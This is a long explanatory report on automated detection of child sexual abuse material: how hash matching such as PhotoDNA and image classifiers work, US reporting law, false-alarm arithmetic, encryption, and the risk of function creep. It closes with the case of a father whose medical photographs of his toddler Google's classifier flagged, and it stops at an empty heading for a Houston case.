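# Detecting child sexual abuse material with AI: child protection, privacy and the risk of wider surveillance

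## How automated detection works, and how it could become surveillance

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image or video that shows the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Possessing it is an offence in many countries. The companies that carry people's photographs and messages use software to find it because their staff could not look at everything users send. In the United States, those companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police forces around the world. Its reporting line, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The companies' reports contained 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the reports.

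Detection software recognises abuse images because people gave it examples of them, and with other examples it would recognise other material. Child protection organisations value it as a way to find children in danger, but many cryptographers and civil liberties groups see it as most of what a government would need to search private communications.

### Copies, new images and conversations

Companies mostly look for copies of known material, meaning images that an organisation such as NCMEC, or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, has confirmed as CSAM and entered on a list. The list holds short codes called hashes instead of pictures, because a company could not lawfully keep a library of abuse images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes entirely when anyone alters the file, even by resizing it, so it catches only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly so,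 when someone resizes or recompresses the image. The software computes the perceptual hash of each picture a user sends and checks how close it is to any hash on the list. Someone has to decide how close a match must be. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford study that drew on interviews with 66 people in companies, police forces and civil society, mention that Meta's open-source hash, PDQ, lets each company set this tolerance.

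Matching detects only material that a person has already identified, but much of what circulates is already known. Companies reported 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years.

New material isn't on any list, so finding it takes a person or a classifier, a model that scores how likely content it has not seen before is to belong to a category. Developers train the model on images of the target and innocent images, and the company sets the score above which an image is flagged. Much of the difficulty comes from the category itself. US law counts the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals as CSAM, and Grossman and colleagues give the example of a baby in a bathtub. One such photograph is a family snapshot,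 while another that looks nearly the same appears designed to arouse a certain kind of viewer. The image itself may not show who took it or why.

A correct detection also doesn't always call for a police investigation of an abuser. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022), who were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ and wrote in a personal capacity, give the example of teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures. The images are illegal, but the response has to be very different. Generative AI increases the need for classifiers, because a newly generated image matches no list of known material. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing AI-generated abuse material, or generating or trying to generate it.

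Grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child to sexually abuse them, leaves no single file to match. Each message may be harmless, and the warning sign is the direction of the conversation. Software therefore has to analyse text over time or the behaviour of accounts. Levy and Robinson describe a new account that contacts many accounts apparently belonging to children, most of which reject it. This could equally be grooming or spam. They add that police can do very little with a tip that contains a suspicious pattern but no content, because surveillance or arrest requires stronger evidence. So a useful grooming detector has to process many ordinary conversations between people who have done nothing wrong. Reports of online enticement, the category that includes grooming, rose 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report it.

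### From a flagged picture to a police force

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a service that can read its users' files, and the photograph's hash is close to one on NCMEC's list. NCMEC analysts reviewed the listed image at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had volunteered to receive them.

The company was not legally required to search, because US law requires companies to report CSAM they know about but not to look for it. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), the duty begins when a company has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, and a separate clause states that nothing in the section obliges anyone to monitor users or to "search, screen, or scan". The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended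 the duty to cover the enticement and sex trafficking of children, and raised the maximum fine for a large company's first wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. The Act did not change the clause about searching, which was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026.

The reason is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, usually meaning searches without a warrant, but does not generally bind private companies. If Congress ordered companies to search, they would be searching on the government's behalf, and courts could throw out the evidence. Grossman and colleagues conclude that a mandate would be unconstitutional and self-defeating. NCMEC avoids telling companies what to look for because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it is a governmental entity or agent, which raises the same problem.

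A moderator at the company may open the photograph to check the match, or the company may report it automatically, either to spare its staff from seeing it or because it has too few moderators. The choice matters because police may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In 2021 another federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company had opened. Two other appeals courts accept a hash match to a previously viewed image as enough to open the file without one. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the Stanford study, recommends that the Supreme Court settle the split. Meanwhile, a box on the report form, "File Viewed by Company", largely determines whether NCMEC can look at the picture.

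The company decides what else to include in the report, such as an email address, an internet address or the time of upload. It must keep the reported material for a year. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, labels the image by content and the child's apparent age, and refers the case to one of 61 regional task forces in the United States or to police in one of 170 countries and territories. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States. More than a tenth of the companies' reports contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. A task force can investigate the report, hand it to local police or drop it, and may need further warrants or subpoenas to learn who is behind the account.

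Between 5% and 7.6% of reports to US task forces end in an arrest, according to estimates given by Grossman and colleagues. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state led to a child's rescue, or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images. These shares are low, but the number of reports is very large, and a report that leads to no arrest or rescue is not necessarily a false alarm. Many reports concern old images or tasteless jokes, and two reports, each of a single upload, can look identical to an officer even when only one of the uploaders is abusing a child. In Britain, Levy and Robinson write, the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021 and sent 20,038 to local forces. That year, more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntary police interviews over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700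 children. Nobody had the data to determine how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports.

The total report counts are an even poorer guide. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* (2025) that its counts don't measure how common the crime is or how many children suffer it. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI business, which had detected suspected CSAM in data for training AI models. Those reports contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim.

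### Rare targets and false alarms

Three numbers describe a detector's errors. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags. Recall is the share of target items it finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are target items, and it is the number that matters most to a moderator reviewing flags or a user under suspicion. Unlike the other two, precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all items that are illegal.

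The formula takes two steps. Out of *N* items with prevalence *p*, *Np* are illegal, and a detector with recall *r* flags *rNp* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) items are innocent, and a detector with false positive rate *f* flags *fN*(1 − *p*) of those. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, and *N* cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In an illustration with invented numbers, users send a billion images a day, one in a million is illegal, and the detector's recall is 90%. The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 illegal images sent each day and misses 100.

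| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.09% |
| one in a million | 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% |
| one in 110 million | 900 | about 9 | about 99% |

Here, more than 99.9% of a detector's alarms are false even if it is right about 99.9% of innocent pictures. For even half of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about as low as the prevalence of illegal images. The other way to raise precision is to search a narrower pool in which illegal images are more common. If one image in a hundred were illegal, perhaps because the company checked only accounts that other users had already complained about, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

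Human review changes the harm a false alarm does but doesn't eliminate it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) put the number of Facebook's moderators at 15,000 in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by fourteen cryptographers and security specialists. If those moderators shared a million false alarms a day, each would review about 67 pictures, which is tedious but possible. However, strangers would then be opening a million innocent people's pictures every day.

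It is hard to tell from the outside how real systems compare. Levy and Robinson describe the false positive rates of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching software, as excellent and the resulting workload as manageable. One of Grossman and colleagues' interviewees described a company that switched on PhotoDNA and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its small team for eight months. That story is second-hand and includes no false positive rate. The two accounts don't really conflict, because even a very low error rate produces a long queue of matches to review on a large enough service, and its length also depends on the choice of lists.

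### Encryption and the two places a scan can run

Everything so far assumes that the company can read the picture, which end-to-end encryption prevents. The sender's device scrambles the message, only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company carries data it cannot read. Server-side scanning, which checks content on the company's computers, therefore cannot check these messages. The company also has less to report, since it seldom gains actual knowledge of what is in messages it cannot read. It still has complaints from users and any records it keeps of who contacts whom.

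Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption, and the result can be sent to someone else. That disclosure distinguishes it from antivirus software, which also inspects files on a device but works for the device's owner. Abelson and colleagues object that client-side scanning works against the owner. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy-enhancing technologies, notes that if the system reports every match, the authorities can infer from the absence of a report that a given phone holds nothing on the list. In 2021 Apple announced a client-side plan for photographs, which security researchers heavily criticized.

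*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a measure in the Senate's version of the annual US defence bill, proposed by the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin. It would let more victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated their abuse, and would penalise certain platforms that fail to report. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects a vote in the second week of December and argues that the measure threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Liability can lead companies to scan even if the law doesn't require it. But courts treat a private search as the government's own if a statute encourages it strongly enough, so a law that put too much pressure on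 companies to scan could endanger the prosecutions it was meant to help.

### The argument that a narrow tool will widen

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified building it. The argument that this could happen to CSAM detection has four steps, and evidence from real systems can support or contradict each one.

1. *The matching software works the same way whatever is on its list.* It compares codes with codes. NCMEC already runs a second list, Take It Down, for people who fear that explicit pictures of them as minors are online, and participating platforms match against it by the same means.
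2. *Whoever controls the list or the model controls the search.* For known material this is usually a child protection organisation together with the company that chooses which lists to load. For a classifier it is whoever picked the training examples.
3. *Adding a target costs little once the system runs.* The expensive parts are the software on every server or phone and the route by which results reach someone. Abelson and colleagues write that only policy keeps a scan from spreading beyond abuse images, and only the lack of a software update keeps it from spreading to voice, text or video.
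4. *Users may be unable to tell.* A hash reveals nothing obvious about the picture behind it, and Microsoft shares PhotoDNA's workings only under a nondisclosure agreement.

There is already pressure to extend detection beyond child abuse. Abelson and colleagues note that the United States, Britain and their allies cited child abuse when they asked for access to encrypted messages, but a 2020 EU Council resolution also cited terrorism and organised crime. They expect court orders against intimate images shared without consent to follow, and then demands from copyright owners. Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *Children Are Not the Enemy*, still list function creep among the main objections to scanning on devices.

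Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. The first is true. The third is right that the change would be easy, but that does not make it inevitable. Whether anyone makes it depends on who asks, who can refuse and who would find out. PhotoDNA did acquire other uses, though some of them may have been worthwhile. The argument is also weaker for scanning on servers than on phones. A company that can read its users' files can already search them for anything, and could still do so if it deleted its CSAM scanner. On a phone with end-to-end encryption, the scanner restores an ability to search that the encryption had removed.

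### The argument that law and design can keep it narrow

Levy and Robinson accept that users cannot currently verify what a client-side scanner is looking for, but think this can be fixed. They propose that child protection organisations around the world maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic proof that the list a device uses has exactly those contents. The organisations would vouch for the list publicly and open it to private audit. A government that wanted to add a dissident's leaflet would then have to get it past all of them. They expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the engineering, but solvable. Their scheme addresses the second and fourth steps above fairly well. It does less to stop a government from ordering a company to install a second list alongside the audited one, and protection against that would have to come from law.

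The law sometimes limits scanning. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment makes government-ordered scanning useless for prosecutions, which gives child protection officials a reason to keep the government out of the search. Human review is another check. If someone at the company or at NCMEC opens a flagged file and finds a political cartoon, they will know that something has gone wrong, as long as they are independent of whoever added the cartoon. The design of a tool can also limit what it does. Levy and Robinson suggest a language model that runs entirely on a child's phone, warns the child when a conversation looks like grooming, and encourages the child to report it. Moderators would see only what the child chose to send.

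Supporters of detection also stress the harm of not searching. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports in 2025 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Companies sent 21.2 million reports that year. Members of the public sent about 170,000, and only some 5,700 came directly from victims. Some of the companies' reports began with a user's complaint, so the gap overstates what scanning alone contributes, but it still suggests that waiting for children to come forward would miss most of what companies now find. Abused children are often too young or too frightened to report anything, and the adult who shares the pictures has no reason to. Survivors are harmed again each time another person opens the file, even after the abuse has stopped, and matching is the only method that can find those copies at scale.

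Ramokapane and colleagues would rather put the effort into designing services that treat children as legitimate users from the start and build in their safety and privacy, instead of adding surveillance afterwards. That could make it harder for a stranger to reach a child, but it would not take down a picture that has been circulating for 20 years.

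## PhotoDNA: matching known images, and the other uses that followed

Most large online services look for known CSAM with PhotoDNA, perceptual hashing software that Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, finished in 2009. No comparable tool has run for so long on so many services, so its record is the best evidence available on how often matching makes mistakes and whether a system built to detect CSAM is later used to find other kinds of content.

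In 2003 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, asked the largest technology firms for a way to get CSAM off their networks. They had produced nothing by 2008, when Microsoft invited Farid to one of their meetings, according to his testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019). Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid decided that a tool would have to process an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, recognise at least 99% of abuse images, and reveal nothing identifiable about the pictures.

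No software of the time could have met those targets if it also had to judge whether a picture showed a child and whether the act was sexual. Farid told Fairbrother (2021), in the podcast interview *Digital Crime Scenes*, that he found a solution after Ernie Allen, then head of NCMEC, mentioned that its staff had already confirmed millions of abuse images by eye and that the same images kept coming back for years. Farid proposed to stop those images from recirculating and leave the rest for later. Microsoft's researchers had a first version of the technique, Farid developed it further, and in December 2009 Microsoft (2009) announced that it was giving the result to NCMEC. To avoid controversy, the first list included only pictures that showed a child under 12 and an explicit sexual act, and that moderators had checked three times.

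### How PhotoDNA compares two pictures

Microsoft has never published the full method. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany, reconstructs it from Farid's papers, a Microsoft presentation and experiments. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes the fine detail that resizing and recompression disturb. It divides the result into 36 overlapping squares. In each square it measures how strongly the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically, giving four numbers. The hash is the resulting 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255. They record roughly where the edges in the picture lie, but not whether it shows a child, or even a person.

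Two copies of a photograph seldom give exactly the same 144 numbers, so the software measures how far apart the two hashes are. For hashes *x* and *y*, the usual measure is the Euclidean distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

The software reports a match if *d* falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches copies that people have altered more, but it also matches unrelated pictures whose edges happen to fall in similar places. Steinebach knows of no official threshold, so each user of the software has to choose one.

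Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, chosen to be confusing. At distance thresholds between 150 and 175, about 99% of recompressed or resized copies still matched their originals, though the software was less reliable after some other changes. No two different photographs were within a distance of 200 of each other. Steinebach calls 150 to 175 a good compromise, but warns that a service checking billions of images against a large list might need a lower threshold.

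PhotoDNA has been less successful at meeting the requirement that a hash reveal nothing about the image. Researchers have used neural networks to rebuild rough images from PhotoDNA hashes, although Steinebach wonders how much of each rebuilt picture comes from the hash and how much from the network's training images. Either way, the work is a reason to be careful about who holds the lists of hashes.

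### What matching has achieved

Farid told Congress that more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports NCMEC received in 2018 came from PhotoDNA. NCMEC staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, and software recognises later copies of them, so analysts don't have to review them again and can spend their time on images nobody has seen before. That year NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about abuse images, other exploitative pictures of identified victims, and predatory text about them. Companies removed the images and videos after 2.6 days on average.

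In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained CSAM or led to it. It added 317,101 new images and videos to its hash list. It has also built Image Intercept, a service that opens the list to smaller companies and start-ups, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection uses PhotoDNA in Arachnid, a program that crawls the web for copies of known images, according to Farid's *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*.

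As with the report totals, these figures don't count offenders or rescued children, since one person can upload many listed images and many people can share the same one. A longer hash list produces more matches even if abuse doesn't increase. NCMEC marked more than 4.5 million reports in 2025 as "informational", because the company had supplied too little information to act on or because the image was viral and NCMEC had already received it many times. The totals also depend on how companies report. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, and Fight the New Drug, an American campaign against pornography, notes that NCMEC had begun to let companies bundle reports of the same viral content. Child protection groups also link part of the fall to Meta's move to end-to-end encryption.

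Farid doesn't think arrests are the right measure. He told Fairbrother that the purpose was always to stop the circulation of pictures that victims know strangers are still looking at, and that putting people in jail was a different matter. By that standard, removing so many copies is a real achievement, though it is hard to say how large without knowing how many remain. Matching can still indirectly help find victims who were not already known. People who trade this material tend to hold hundreds or thousands of files, so one match can justify a warrant to search the rest, which may include images that are on no list.

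### Where "one in 50 billion" comes from

Supporters of scanning often say that PhotoDNA wrongly flags only one image in 50 billion, but published figures vary widely. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Farid put the rate at "less than one in 1 billion" at a briefing in December 2009. ICMEC, the international counterpart of NCMEC, has given one in 10 billion. Steinebach cites an NCMEC claim of less than one in a trillion and advises treating it with caution. The rate of one in 50 billion was among the 2008 requirements. Farid's 2019 testimony gave it as the "expected error rate" without explaining how it had been measured. By 2023 the European Commission was reporting it to the European Parliament as an estimate based on testing.

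In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers from KU Leuven in Belgium, tested PhotoDNA by running a leaked copy on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They measured the distance between the hashes of every pair, then checked which of the close pairs showed different pictures.

| Threshold | Pairs of different pictures that matched | Share of photographs in such a pair | Similar pairs that failed to match |
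|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 0.001% | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | 0.03% | 17.8% |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses its 2008 targets by many orders of magnitude. For false alarms, whether it does depends on what the target meant. Comparing 202,599 photographs with one another takes about 20 billion comparisons, and the stricter threshold produced one false match. That rate of one in 20 billion is close to Farid's figure, and a single event is too little evidence to tell the two apart. At a threshold of 175, the rate is much worse, about one in 640 million. Steinebach's tests could not have detected either rate, since the larger of them made only about 96 million comparisons.

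A company checks each picture against the whole list of hashes. If *q* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the list holds *L* hashes, an innocent picture's chance of matching something is about *Lq*. NCMEC shares 12.1 million hashes. If all of them were PhotoDNA hashes of images, which they are not, and *q* really were one in 50 billion, about one innocent picture in 4,000 would trigger a match, or about 240,000 for every billion checked. So the famous figure of one in 50 billion could be roughly right for a single comparison but far too low as the chance that an innocent picture triggers a match.

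Real services probably do better than this, because portraits of celebrities resemble one another more than ordinary photographs do. The Leuven researchers found no false matches in a set of pictures without people. In 2011 Microsoft said that PhotoDNA had checked more than two billion pictures on its services and found about 2,500 matches. Even if all of those were false, the rate would have been one in 800,000, though the list of known images was far shorter then. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024. This is presumably the share of flagged items that turned out to be innocent, since 0.12% of all the pictures Meta checks would mean more than a million false alarms per billion. It would also leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

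The missed matches in the Leuven test probably look worse than they are. PhotoDNA is meant to find copies of one photograph, but the test's "similar" pairs included separate photographs of someone in nearly the same pose. Steinebach's 99% is therefore the more relevant number. Neither study used actual CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold it to cooperate, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper. Until one does, only the companies and NCMEC could establish how well PhotoDNA works on such material, and they have published very little.

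### Wrong entries on the list

If the software confuses two different pictures, a moderator who opens the file will see a beach or a birthday party and dismiss the match. The list itself can also be wrong. If an analyst adds a lawful picture to it, the software will find every copy on every service that loads the list, and a stricter matching threshold won't help. Companies that report matches without opening them will pass the mistake on. Even moderators who look may defer to the list, because the pictures most likely to be there by mistake are the ambiguous ones.

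NCMEC's three reviews are meant to keep doubtful entries off its list. The Internet Watch Foundation, which also keeps a list of web addresses for internet providers to block, made such an entry in December 2008. It listed a Wikipedia page that displayed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, which shows a naked girl. Large British providers blocked the page, and this also stopped many people in Britain from editing Wikipedia. The Foundation reversed its decision within days, citing the picture's age and wide availability. People noticed the block because Wikipedia is famous and its editors complained, but an obscure photograph on a hash list would have no such defenders.

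### The shared database of terrorist content

In 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, announced eGLYPH, which applied similar hashing to extremist images, video and audio, according to the group's *Tech Companies Fail to Curb Online Abuses*. That December, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist material they had removed from their services. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, limited the database to the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos. Each company would choose what to contribute and check any match against its own rules, and no match would lead to automatic removal.

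No law required the companies to do this. They relied on their terms of service, although AFP's *Major tech firms team up to curb 'terrorist content'* (2016) reported that they were responding to pressure from governments. In 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database as a nonprofit.

The database did widen, as GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes. At first it covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list of Al-Qaida, ISIL and their associates. In March 2019 a white supremacist live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He belonged to no listed group, so GIFCT added a category for footage that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, including PDFs. It no longer follows any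 single government's list. By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, and GIFCT had 39 member companies. X, formerly Twitter, had left that year.

The 2019 change is hard to object to. The original rule let companies match an ISIL execution video but not the Christchurch footage, which makes little sense if the purpose is to stop killers from using the internet to publicise murder. GIFCT also published the change, and its operating board, made up of member companies, must approve each new attack before members can add footage of it.

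The later growth is harder to judge. About 92% of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour, and roughly three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, a much looser category than recordings of murders. Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps its own hash list, points out that whether such material breaks a rule or a law often depends on context. A clip of an attack may be propaganda when one account posts it and journalism or evidence of a war crime when another does, but its hash is the same. CSAM has very little of this problem, which is a large part of why matching suits it so well.

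Outside checks on the entries are weak. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement can use the database, and members had left feedback on about 2% of the hashes by the end of 2025. Most of that feedback agreed with the entry, but the sample is small and presumably not random. Members sometimes delete the original file when their retention period ends, after which nobody can check what the hash stood for. GIFCT recognises the problem and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with human rights reviews, advisers from civil society and regular reporting.

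GIFCT planned a working group for 2026 on sharing other signals, including web addresses and "user journey mapping". If that means tracing how people move between services, it would be a bigger step than adding any new category of file, because companies would be sharing information about people as well as pictures.

### Intimate images shared without consent

When someone posts nude photographs of a former partner, copies can keep circulating, as they do with images of child abuse. In December 2021 the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British charity service, launched StopNCII with Meta's support. An adult selects the pictures on their phone or computer, the device computes the hashes, and only the hashes leave it. Participating companies then look for matches. NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for pictures of minors. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions, covering more than 273,000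 images and videos.

This extends the technique, but unusually, the people in the pictures decide what goes on the list. That addresses much of the worry about governments slipping in targets. It also creates a different weakness, because no analyst sees a picture before its hash goes out, so anyone could submit a politician's embarrassing but lawful photograph. The safeguard has to come afterwards, when a company finds a match and someone looks at it.

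Companies joined these schemes voluntarily, but the law has since changed. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US statute that shares its name with NCMEC's service, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. American law thus requires companies to try to find copies of reported intimate images but still does not require them to look for CSAM, probably because the Act aims to get images removed, whereas CSAM reports are used in prosecutions, where the Fourth Amendment applies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the Act does too little to deter people from using false requests to censor lawful material. In Britain the regulator, Ofcom, first recommended hash matching for CSAM, and in 2025 it consulted on recommending it for terrorist content and intimate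 images too.

These extensions seem to me the easiest to defend, because the victim asks for the search, the harm closely resembles the one that justified PhotoDNA, and legislators and regulators debated the rules in public. They are also clear examples of a method spreading from one target to the next.

### Cleanfeed and the film studios

The British case involves blocking web addresses rather than matching images. In 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, introduced a system known as Cleanfeed to stop its customers from reaching web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list. The system first picked out traffic heading for any server that hosted a listed page, then checked the exact address the customer had asked for. The second check avoided blocking a whole site for one page, and applying it only to the selected traffic kept the cost down. BT did this voluntarily, with encouragement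 from the government, and other large providers set up their own systems.

Six Hollywood studios then asked the High Court to make BT use the system against Newzbin2, a members' site that helped people find pirated films. They had already won a case against the operators of its predecessor, but the site had reappeared abroad. The studios relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which lets the court issue an injunction against a service provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright. BT argued, among other things, that the order would amount to general monitoring of its customers, which European law forbade. In July 2011 Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios. He found the order proportionate partly because BT already had the technology and was using it for another purpose.

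This is function creep almost exactly as critics describe it, because a system built to combat child abuse made it easier to impose a duty concerning films. In 2012 the court ordered other providers to block The Pirate Bay, and in 2014 the same judge extended blocking to sites that sold counterfeit luxury goods. Parliament had passed no specific provision for trade marks, so he relied on the High Court's general power to grant injunctions.

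The decision was also made openly. A judge applied a published statute, BT's lawyers argued against the order, and anyone can read the reasons. The Internet Watch Foundation's own list still covered only child sexual abuse. Courts could have ordered blocking under Section 97A even without Cleanfeed, though a provider with no blocking system could have made a much stronger argument about the cost. Whether the result is acceptable depends mostly on one's view of blocking pirate sites. The more general worry is that BT and the Foundation had kept the original system narrow, but neither had the power to keep it that way once a court ordered a wider use.

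### Has PhotoDNA itself stayed narrow?

Farid dismisses the slippery-slope argument. He told Fairbrother in 2021 that PhotoDNA had run for more than ten years without leading to the predicted disasters, such as the suppression of political dissent. He added that spam and malware filters could block links to newspapers, yet nobody campaigns against them. Five years later, his first point still holds up fairly well. Most services that use PhotoDNA use it for CSAM, and no government is known to have slipped dissidents' pictures into NCMEC's list. Misuse on any significant scale would be hard to hide, because 78 companies receive the list and moderators at many of them open the matches.

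YouTube was already using its Content ID matching system against copyright infringement before PhotoDNA came out, so some of the later uses of matching might well have arrived without PhotoDNA.

But Farid has also given the best account of how removing one kind of material creates pressure to remove others. He told Congress that the companies held back before 2008 because they feared that once they could remove CSAM, they would have "no defense" for tolerating other abuses. He agrees that there is no defense for tolerating them, and he went on to help build eGLYPH. He and his critics therefore agree on more of this history than they seem to. They disagree about whether moderating terrorist videos is a step down a slippery slope or overdue progress, and about how likely the same pressure is to reach political speech one day.

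The more serious limit on his argument is the conditions under which PhotoDNA has run. American companies have used it on servers they could already search, with a list that a separate nonprofit compiles, under a constitution that penalises the government for ordering the search. Such a company can look for something else by loading another list, as GIFCT's members did, and PhotoDNA's own record stays clean. Fifteen years of restraint is decent evidence that those conditions work, but much weaker evidence about scanning that a government orders or that runs on people's phones, where most of them would be missing.

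## Google's image classifier and the parents it reported

Matching cannot detect new images of child sexual abuse because they are not yet on any list, so Google built a classifier to find them. In *Using AI to help organizations detect and report child sexual abuse material*, Todorovic and Chaudhuri (2018) announced that other organisations could use it through the Content Safety API. More than 200 soon asked for access, according to Google's *Continuing the fight against child sexual abuse online*.

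### From training images to a review queue

A classifier has to learn from confirmed abuse images, which almost nobody may lawfully hold. Google trained its model on material it had already found in users' accounts, along with harmless pictures the model might misclassify, such as babies in the bath. Thorn, an American nonprofit that supplies detection software to online platforms, trains its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline.

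Classifiers work less well when they are trained on substitutes for real abuse images. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, built models for a Polish hotline that collects illegal images reported by the public. A model trained only on adult pornography and ordinary photographs classified about 71% of the hotline's images correctly, compared with about 90% for a model trained on the hotline's own images.

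A company that lowers the score needed for a flag finds more abuse images but also sends more innocent pictures to its reviewers. The process Google describes for its partners starts with pictures from user complaints or a web crawler, filters them for pornography, runs the classifier and ends with human review. Once reviewers confirm a new image, its hash can join the lists, according to Google's *What is CSAM?*, and matching software can then catch later copies.

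This handover may explain two figures that seem to disagree. Google credited the classifier with finding almost 100% more CSAM than matching alone had found. Yet Jasper (2022), writing for Google in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, said that about 90% of the imagery the company was reporting in 2022 matched known material. The figures could both be right because an image counts as new only the first time it is found, and every later copy counts as known.

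### The San Francisco case

On a Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and sore. A nurse told the family to send photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment the next morning. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, Kashmir Hill's 2022 article in The New York Times, identifies the father only as Mark. He took the pictures on an Android phone, and his wife uploaded them to the health provider from her iPhone. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection.

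Mark's phone also automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. The classifier analyzed only the images, which did not show that a nurse had asked for them. Hill, who later saw the photographs, thought the flag was understandable because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals.

Under Google's procedure, a moderator then checked the photos. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise conditions that parents might photograph. Claire Lilley, who ran the company's child safety operations, told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, which had been taken to show swelling.

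Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. Reviewers also searched the rest of the account and flagged a video from six months earlier that showed a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. He appealed and explained the infection, though Google had no proof of it. The company rejected the appeal within days and gave no further reason.

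Google's report went to NCMEC, where 40 analysts gave priority to new images. That is sensible, but it means a classifier's mistake gets more urgent attention than a false match to an old image.

Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had served warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked because Google provided both and had disabled his account. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. The investigator told him that only Google could restore the account. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company again refused to restore the account.

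### The Houston case

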